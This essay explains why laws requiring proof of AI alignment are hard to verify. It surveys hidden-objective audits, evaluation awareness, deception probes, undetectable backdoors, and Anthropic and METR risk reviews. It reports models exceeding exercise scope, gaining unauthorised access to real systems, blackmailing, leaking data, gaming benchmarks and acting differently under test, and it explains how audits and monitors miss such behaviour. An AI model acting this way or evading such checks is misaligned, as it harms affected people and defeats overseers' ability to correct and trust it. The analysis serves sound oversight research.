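# AI laws and agreements that depend on verifying model alignment

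## What would it mean to verify that an AI model is aligned?

Governments have begun to write rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these rules concern things an official can count or read, like the amount of computing power a company used or the contents of a report it filed. Other laws, bills and treaty proposals depend on a claim about the model itself. They would allow a release or a training run only if the model has safe goals, conceals nothing, or keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it misbehave. Such a condition requires verification, meaning a check by which someone other than the developer can confirm a claim about a model or a developer's conduct. No reliable check yet exists for claims about a model's goals, because of how developers make these models.

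### How a model acquires its goals

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. For a chatbot, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the text that should follow. Developers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. In pre-training, a program shows the network billions or trillions of examples, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers turn the network into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or software score them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more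 likely.

Developers train a model by rewarding its outputs, not by entering a goal, and different inner tendencies can produce the same outputs. One model might score well because it tends towards honesty and another because it has learned what graders like to hear, and no one could tell them apart from the scores alone.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a colleague's remark that AI systems "are grown more than they are built". A character in a video game speaks a line because a programmer put it there, and an inspector with the source code could find it. An inspector who opened up a trained model would instead find billions of numbers. By the time of the essay, Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that match human concepts, in one medium-sized model,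 but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that each added layer of training, feedback and filters makes it harder to identify why a model behaves as it does.

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles they want a model to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out these duties. An inspector can read such a document to learn what the developer intended, but it gives little evidence of the model's actual goals.

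### Alignment and hidden objectives

Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and dispositions match what its developers or society intend. The difference between developers and society matters when drafting a law, because a model could match its developer's wishes perfectly and still endanger the public. Alignment can also fail in more than one way. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article, uses the parable of an executive who wants productivity and orders an AI system to maximise the number of paperclips. The system kills people to get raw material. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, because the objective poorly expressed what the executive valued. In a failure of inner alignment, the model's behaviour departs from its objective, which may itself be sound.

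A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not reveal in ordinary use or testing. Researchers can deliberately train models to have something close to this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They trained an openly available model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected these admissions, had another model rewrite them to remove anything that revealed the behaviour, and trained on the rewritten versions. The models then admitted to the behaviour far less often but still showed it.

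These behaviours were all planted, and some, such as flattery, are habits more than goals. According to CSIS, it remains unproven that a model can develop, on its own, a stable aim of undermining human control; the known cases of blackmail or sabotage in tests may be strategies prompted by particular situations. Legislators can worry about models developing such an aim before the question is settled. The experiment does show that a model can have an undisclosed behaviour and deny it when questioned directly.

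### Four things a clause can be about

A legislator with this worry can aim a clause at an input, a procedure, a capability or a disposition.

An input is something that went into making the model. The most commonly used input is training computation, and laws often set a threshold, such as 10^26 operations, above which duties apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favour this measure because it is quantifiable, developers and officials can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. For example, fifty thousand chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform roughly 10^26 operations in sixty days. An inspector could check that figure from the chip count, running time and power bills without examining the model.

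A procedure is something the developer did, such as running a test or writing a risk assessment. Here the inspector looks for records, and the records can be genuine while the work behind them is poor. A company can choose easy questions, test an earlier version of the model or leave out the bad runs. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could have developers register their tests, with the datasets and metrics, to allay suspicions of manipulation. (The ranking is rough. Finding out whether a company published a document takes a minute, which is less than any audit of its chips.)

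A capability is what the model can do. The inspector now has to examine the model, though with some help from well-tried mathematics. In item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ how sharply success depends on the difference, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A model that repeatedly solves hard problems therefore has the ability to solve them, whatever else is true of it. Failure is less informative, because the tester may have asked badly or the model may have held back.

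A disposition is what the model will tend to do. Researchers also call it a propensity, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, find that word more flexible and less loaded than "alignment". The exam formula does not fit dispositions, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain, because both too much and too little of a tendency can spoil the result. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. They therefore multiply two curves, one rising and one falling:

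$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Success is likely only when the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. A pass shows that the model's tendency is within the band for that situation, but other situations have different bands. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also object that existing tests reduce a tendency to a single score that changes with the mix of situations, and that many tests ask a model what it would do in a situation instead of putting it in that situation.

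Even the tools for measuring a model's dispositions are unfinished. Romero and colleagues wrote scales for 28 tendencies, from risk aversion to the need for power, and had one language model generate test questions, each with an intended range on a seven-step scale. A second language model, given the questions without those ranges, identified the exact range in 30.5 per cent of 8,374 cases and came within one step at both ends in 83.2 per cent. This exercise tested the questions but did not measure any model's dispositions.

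The easier a legal requirement is to check, the less closely it relates to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training computation as a very imperfect proxy for risk, further removed from it than capabilities are, and concludes that compute thresholds should not set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler agree that computation should serve only as a first filter. A requirement about a model's dispositions is much closer to what people fear from a misaligned model, but it is the hardest for an inspector to check.

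### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective, and a presence claim is a claim that it has that property. Although a single well-documented failure can prove a presence claim, no finite run of good behaviour can prove that the property is absent.

Testing can put a statistical upper limit on how often a model fails. If a tester runs $n$ trials without seeing a failure, and those trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For ten thousand trials, that limit is 0.03 per cent. At a million conversations a day, this would still allow up to 300 failures daily, which may be tolerable if the failures are bad restaurant advice but not if they are sabotage.

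If a model has a hidden objective, its behaviour in tests may not be a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model which hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A clean record is evidence against a hidden objective only to the extent that a model with the objective would be less likely to produce it. If such a model reveals its objective in one test out of a thousand on average, its chance of passing 10,000 tests is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record is strong evidence. If it can always tell a test from real use and behaves well in every test, its chance of passing is 1, and a clean record provides no evidence. The value of a clean record therefore depends heavily on how well models recognise tests, an ability researchers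 call evaluation awareness.

Regulators approve drugs and bridges without proof that they are safe, and the law has standards, such as reasonable care, that don't require certainty. But an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, which a bridge cannot do. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The laboratory results were accurate, but regulators could learn very little from them about the cars' emissions on the road.

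Seth and Sankarapu consider tests of a model's outputs sufficient to show that a capability is present and to set bounds on bias or on specified kinds of robustness. They do not think these tests can show the absence of deception or hidden objectives, for which they want evidence from inside the model. Amodei, whose company runs such tests, compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists, because the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them.

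### When the law acts, and who has to prove what

The damage from a missing check depends on when the law applies. Under approval before release, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, a vaccine maker must submit its studies to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for approval. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license advanced AI models in a similar way. Other proposals would require approval before training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems, with a compute threshold to flag training runs for risk assessment before they start.

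Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing transfers well to AI. Examiners can base a crash test on real accidents because they know what cars are for, but general-purpose models have no particular task. Developers also update their models often, and an update can change the behaviour that examiners approved. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team, estimates that setting up an agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

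Under liability after harm, the developer may release the model without permission but has to pay if it injures someone. A court then considers whether a particular output harmed a particular victim, which is a presence claim. The victim may struggle to show what caused the injury, but nobody has to show in advance that the model lacks a hidden objective. The drawback is that the remedy comes after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay.

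The burden of proof matters just as much, and it can decide the outcome by itself when the claim is that something is absent. Suppose nobody can establish whether a model has a hidden objective. If the developer must prove that it has none, the model stays off the market, and so does every rival. If the regulator must prove that it has one, the model goes on sale, even though the evidence is the same.

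Verification in the sense used here also requires an outsider to do the checking, so a developer's own certificate does not count. That leaves the state or private auditors. Guha and colleagues found neither ready in 2024, because no American agency was well placed or equipped to audit AI systems, and private audits require trust in the auditors' independence and accuracy.

### One clause in four versions

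Imagine a statute that begins "A developer may release a frontier model only if" and ends in one of four ways.

| Object | Ending of the clause | What an inspector would have to observe to find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "its training used fewer than 10^26 operations." | Chip, power or cloud-computing records that add up to more |
| Procedure | "the developer has first run the tests in Schedule 1 and filed the results." | A missing or late filing, or logs that contradict it |
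| Capability | "the model cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon." | One session in which the model gives guidance that experts judge would work |
| Disposition | "the model has no hidden objective." | The model acting on an undisclosed goal, and evidence that a goal, not an error or a user's instruction, produced the act |

An inspector could conceivably catch a breach of any of these versions. The disposition version is a problem because the words "only if" require someone to confirm, before release, that there is no breach to find. The capability version has a milder form of this problem, since a better tester might later find a capability that today's tester missed.

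A clause is premised on verification if it can work as written only when someone can make the check. The disposition version requires a check that nobody can yet make reliably. An official applying it could refuse every model or accept clean test results as proof, which would in effect replace it with the procedure version without a vote. Small changes in wording can remove the dependence. "A developer shall withdraw a model once an inspector finds a hidden objective in it" concerns the same disposition but requires action only after a finding, so it can work without a reliable check, though it offers no protection until then. A duty to test for hidden objectives and file the results is a procedure clause, even if it uses the word "alignment".

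## What can an inspector establish about a model today?

An official applying the clause about hidden objectives would probably begin with a behavioural evaluation, a test based only on the model's outputs. It requires only the access a paying customer has. Testers give the model a task or stage a situation, then record and score what it does. They can repeat this thousands of times, changing one detail at a time.

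Tests like these are good at finding problems. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on an exercise in which it had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate under those conditions is probably between 11 and 35 per cent.

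An inspector could establish all of that from the logs, but it is harder to determine why the model did it. Over-eagerness to finish a task could leave much the same log as a settled disregard for other people's property, and to apply a clause about dispositions, someone has to tell the two apart.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Had all 43 runs been clean, the institute would have learned rather little about the model's safety. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the $3/n$ limit:

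$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes 43 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to roughly $4.7/n$, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials to establish the same one-in-a-million bound.

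Asking a model three million short questions is affordable, but three million attempts at an hour-long task would keep a thousand copies of the model busy for about four months, and someone would then have to review the results. Outside evaluators work on a much smaller scale. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, METR (2026) used five tasks and had access for ten business days. Both evaluations tested capability, and a few hard tasks can reveal a good deal about that, but samples this small can't show that a model almost never does something.

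Test runs can also easily fail to be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios and runs 100 small variations of each. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the 10,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

A developer's own logs provide a far larger sample, but the number of failures found depends on how the developer searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missed a batch of relevant transcripts, and the fourth case was found in August, while staff were assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first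 pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is decent evidence about one kind of failure, but the search would miss harmful actions that didn't involve internet access.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness undermines the $3/n$ rule in a way that extra trials may not repair. Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose that it behaves well in every one of those. Only the other trials carry information, so the bound becomes

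$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

If $r$ is 99 per cent, the tester needs 300 million trials instead of three million. A worse problem is that the tester doesn't know $r$, and without an upper limit on $r$ the formula gives no bound. If a model remarks that a scenario looks artificial, that can show it sometimes recognises tests, but the absence of such remarks doesn't show that it never does.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is real but doesn't measure its size. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR agreed with three of the company's four key claims, but marked as "Uncertain" the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had relied on artificially generated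 scenarios, including honeypots (staged temptations to misbehave), without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them and acted differently as a result. Anthropic replied in part that it generated fresh scenarios for each run, but METR expected that models could recognise them as artificial anyway.

By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers engaged in blackmail, leaked information, and distinguished test settings from deployment. Training can also spoil a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game those benchmarks.

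METR had another reason for its doubt in March. It knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which gave it the impression that there might be more. METR was right, since the fourth security incident, which Anthropic found in August, had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident also shows another risk of evaluation awareness, which is that a model that behaves worse because it believes nothing is real can do damage if that belief is wrong. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

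### Searching a model for a planted objective

If outputs can mislead, an inspector will want white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. In the best-known trial of such an audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just specific habits.

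Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and probing conversations with the model. The fourth team could only send the model inputs and read its answers, and did not find it.

Seth and Sankarapu treat this result as the positive case for looking inside a model. It is encouraging, but only four teams took part, and the three that succeeded had the training data as well as the weights, so it doesn't show how an inspector would do with the weights alone. The training data also described the flaws the model exploited, which is an unusually good clue. If a model acquired an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

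A larger experiment produced less reassuring results. Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated investigator from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested it on the 56 models with planted behaviours in *AuditBench*, running it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The investigator was told that each model had a hidden behaviour. It submitted ten guesses per run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most useful additional tool used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent without requiring access to the target's internals.

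The white-box tools did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had received the milder of two kinds of training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected good evidence a tool had produced, or failed to distinguish it from noise. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect a weak investigator more than weak tools, and a stronger investigator might do better.

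The tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of document-trained models, but its advantage largely disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stronger training against disclosure. An inspector would not know which of these a commercial model resembled. The choice of tool also changed what the investigator noticed. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that stages standard scenarios, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without.

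A clean audit is useful evidence, but it falls far short of confirming that a model "has no hidden objective". Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that a model has a hidden objective, and commissions an audit that would find such an objective 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5 per cent. Even the assumption of no false alarms is generous. The headline success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had something planted in them.

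### Reading deception from activations

A probe is a more modest tool than an audit. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations $h$. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them,

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and raises a flag when $s$ passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by fitting them to examples that they have already labelled, in this case honest and deceptive responses. The probe measures whether the model's internal state at that moment resembles its state in the deceptive examples.

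In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried such probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. In one of the test situations, the model concealed insider trading. They reported AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the threshold was set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses.

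These results are impressive, but as Seth and Sankarapu point out, the method needed the model's weights and activations and a separate set of examples for checking the probe, none of which outside verifiers have under current legal instruments. It also needed people who already knew which responses were deceptive. They know this for a staged case of insider trading, but there are no labelled examples for a hidden objective that nobody has identified, so the inspector has to hope that it resembles the staged kind in the model's activations.

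Another problem is that most of the probe's alarms will be false if deception is rare. If a service produces a million responses a day and 100 are deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of those 100 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. This would still help a monitoring team a lot, since they would have about ten thousand responses to check instead of a million. But the probe is less suitable for certifying a model, because it measures only what is active while the model produces a particular response and may not detect an objective that isn't in play during the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

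Probes can still reveal things that a model's outputs don't show. Seth and Sankarapu describe work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Using a probe, researchers found that the internal signal for refusing a request can drop sharply partway through, before the answer begins. Sparse autoencoders, the method behind the millions of "features" in Amodei's essay, are a more ambitious attempt to break a model's activity down into human concepts. In several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, they did worse on practical tasks than simple probes or even random baselines.

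### What a proof would have to cover

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, while testing checks only a sample. Engineers already use proofs for some safety-critical software, and they also work on neural networks if the network is small and the property is precise. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of prototype networks, each with 300 internal units, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A typical property was that the network would not give certain advice if an approaching aircraft was within certain distances and angles. A frontier model, however, has billions of weights, and nobody has expressed the absence of a hidden objective as a condition on a model's inputs and outputs.

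Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that the obstacle goes deeper than size. The paper asks for three things from a check. It should be sound, so that it never certifies a misaligned system. It should be complete, so that it never rejects an aligned one. And it should be tractable, which means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. If alignment means good behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs, Agarwal concludes, no check can have all three properties, though it can have any two. (Stamping every model "aligned" is complete and very fast.)

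Deciding whether a neural network satisfies a property on all its inputs is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case, and computer scientists widely believe that none exists. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for all of them, however long it runs.

The second theorem is about information, and Agarwal illustrates it with a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two values. An inspector who tests no inputs in that range cannot tell the systems apart. After $n$ tests, there is always an untested gap at least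 $1/(n+1)$ wide, so an inspector who never certifies a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones.

The theorems prove less than the paper's title suggests. As Agarwal acknowledges, undecidability does not apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed limit on input length and finite numerical precision. NP-hardness does apply, but it concerns the worst case among all possible networks, and a particular network could be much easier to check, especially if its designers built it for that purpose. It is still possible to prove properties over a bounded range of inputs. Statistical statements such as "with 95 per cent confidence, it fails in fewer than one case in a million" also remain possible, because the theorems concern guarantees without any chance of error. The proof of the second theorem also assumes that the inspector learns only from the system's answers. An inspector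 allowed to read $\theta$ in the toy example could settle the question at once. Reading billions of weights does not amount to understanding them, but that is a difficulty for interpretability and not a consequence of this theorem. A legislator can conclude from the paper that no fast, perfect certificate will cover every model and every input, but not that inspectors can learn nothing.

An older theorem deals with a dishonest developer. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A backdoor here is a secret key that lets its holder control the output by slightly altering almost any input. The paper proves two main results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

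The first result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of internet security relies on. A malicious trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that an inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered and honest versions differ. The second result is more alarming because it holds even when the inspector has the complete network and its training data, but it also requires more assumptions. It covers only networks trained by particular methods that rely heavily on random numbers, chiefly one called random Fourier features, so it does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. It also requires that a certain mathematical problem from lattice cryptography be hard.

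The first result has broader implications for the law, because if a statute gives inspectors only query access, a sufficiently skilled and dishonest developer could in principle defeat any amount of testing. Neither result shows that a goal that arises by accident in training would be equally hard to find, since both depend on someone deliberately hiding a backdoor. Both also apply to inspecting a finished model. An outsider who watched the training would be in a much better position, though in the second case they would also have to supply or check the random numbers.

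### How METR judged a "low" risk

No regulator has yet had to combine all this evidence into a verdict about a frontier model's goals, but Anthropic has tried to, and METR has checked the attempt. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument is a chain of claims, one of which is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". The report gives four reasons for this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that the company designed to be adversarial, the particular training of the models in question, and the results of the alignment assessment. Each reason on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

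Combining modest reasons in this way is legitimate if they are independent. Two reasons that each cut the odds fivefold will together cut them 25-fold. But if the company's experience with earlier models came from the same kinds of test as its assessment of the new ones, undetected evaluation awareness would weaken both reasons, and together they would cut the odds by much less than multiplying suggests.

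Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

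Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed an argument without examining a model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

A verdict that relies on a model's limited capabilities is also a claim of absence, because it requires an upper limit on what the model can do. Such limits have become harder to support. In March METR objected that Anthropic's main evidence for one on Opus 4.6 was a small survey of its own employees. In June METR could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities because it had too few sufficiently hard tasks, although it still thought the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several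 weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated and that its rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". In November, after an assessment with far more access to non-public data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later METR published further measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

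METR's evaluators also admitted in their March review that they would have been less confident in their conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An authority that had to approve models before release would not have that evidence. The evaluators complained that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against the claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Cotra makes the same complaint about the industry as a whole. She considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

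An inspector could therefore sign a statement like METR's that the expected harm from a given model is probably low for now. METR has been careful not to make the separate claim that the model has no hidden objective. In its September summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, which focused on whether the model would speed up AI research, METR wrote that it did not attempt to assess whether the model "has or does not have particular alignment properties".

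## Do current laws really depend on a check that cannot be made?

METR could leave the question of Opus 5.5's alignment open, but in a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that governments have written rules that require an answer. They say that rules from 2019 onwards increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, resists the early stages of loss of control and has only limited catastrophic capabilities. The auditing experiments largely support their doubts about tests of outputs, but the paper makes a weaker case that the laws require such evidence.

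### How the inventory works

Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 instruments (statutes, treaties, guidelines and voluntary codes). They count 17 as new, from 13 jurisdictions, and include the other four for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, the AI companies' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. For each instrument, they judged how much access to a model is needed to produce the evidence it accepts, and how much access outside verifiers can get. They call the difference the audit gap.

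They measure access on a five-level scale, adapted from earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. With behavioural access, a verifier sends inputs and reads outputs. "Outside-the-box" access adds documents, such as a summary of the training data. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secured computer. White-box access, in this paper, covers the training data and training process as well as the full weights. At the top is "state-embedded" access, where a state body examines the model under its own legal powers, as in China. (That last step changes who is looking, and not obviously how much they see.)

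The benchmark for what verifiers can reach is the highest level of access that four testing organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument is rated green if that access is enough, amber if it falls short but a special access arrangement could make up the difference, and red if verifiers do not yet use the necessary tools at scale. The ratings for the seven main cases are as follows.

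| Instrument | Access its evidence presumes | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify and its framework for generative AI | Behavioural | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
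| Council of Europe AI convention | Behavioural | Amber |
| OECD recommendation (2019) | Behavioural | Amber |

Seth and Sankarapu conclude that each of the seven has at least one claim for which the available access does not match the presumed access. Singapore comes closest to a full match because its testing toolkit mostly covers properties that output tests can settle, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

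### Problems with the coding

Only four of the 21 rows were checked against primary legal text: Article 55, SB 53, Singapore's toolkit and China's rules for generative AI. The rest, including those for South Korea and the Council of Europe, rely on secondary sources and official summaries. Although it was checked, the row for SB 53, the transparency law that California enacted in 2025, wrongly states that the law has no civil penalties. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and a California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

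They also acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, since they had to decide what access a verifier should be able to get. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that.

A bigger problem is that the colours do not follow the stated rule. Outside testers have at least behavioural access, so an instrument that presumes only behavioural access should be green. The Council of Europe convention and the OECD recommendation presume only that, but they are amber. SB 53 and South Korea's Act have the same access code but different colours. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is also amber, although the inventory gives it no access level.

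The paper's worked example for SB 53 explains the discrepancy. The paper took the law to require claims about the absence of hidden objectives, and coloured the row red because it found that tests and documents could not establish such claims. The colours therefore compare what it would take to prove a claim with what verifiers can do. That comparison is useful, but it reveals a gap in a law only if the law requires the claim. SB 53 does not mention hidden objectives. It does define catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control" of its developer, but on the face of the text, a developer that assessed this risk and truthfully reported that it could not rule it out would have met its reporting duty.

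The paper tested how sensitive its result was by recolouring the five most contestable amber rows, and the overall finding survived. But the test kept the assumption that each instrument makes claims about absence, which is the part most in doubt. Several of the 17 instruments are also not binding, including Canada's and Australia's, which have "voluntary" in their titles and so can hardly require proof.

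### How the authors answer their critics

Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators in other fields often require a documented process when nobody can verify the outcome. But they argue that, for the gravest risks, "the statutory text claims more than the process accountability produces". That may be true of some statutes, but their leading example is a provision in Article 14 of the EU AI Act under which human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. This provision concerns a person's understanding of results and does not require anyone to show that the system lacks a hidden goal.

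Good tests and a well-argued safety case are enough for aircraft and medical devices, but they are less likely to be enough for frontier models. Engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas frontier models have no comparable limits.

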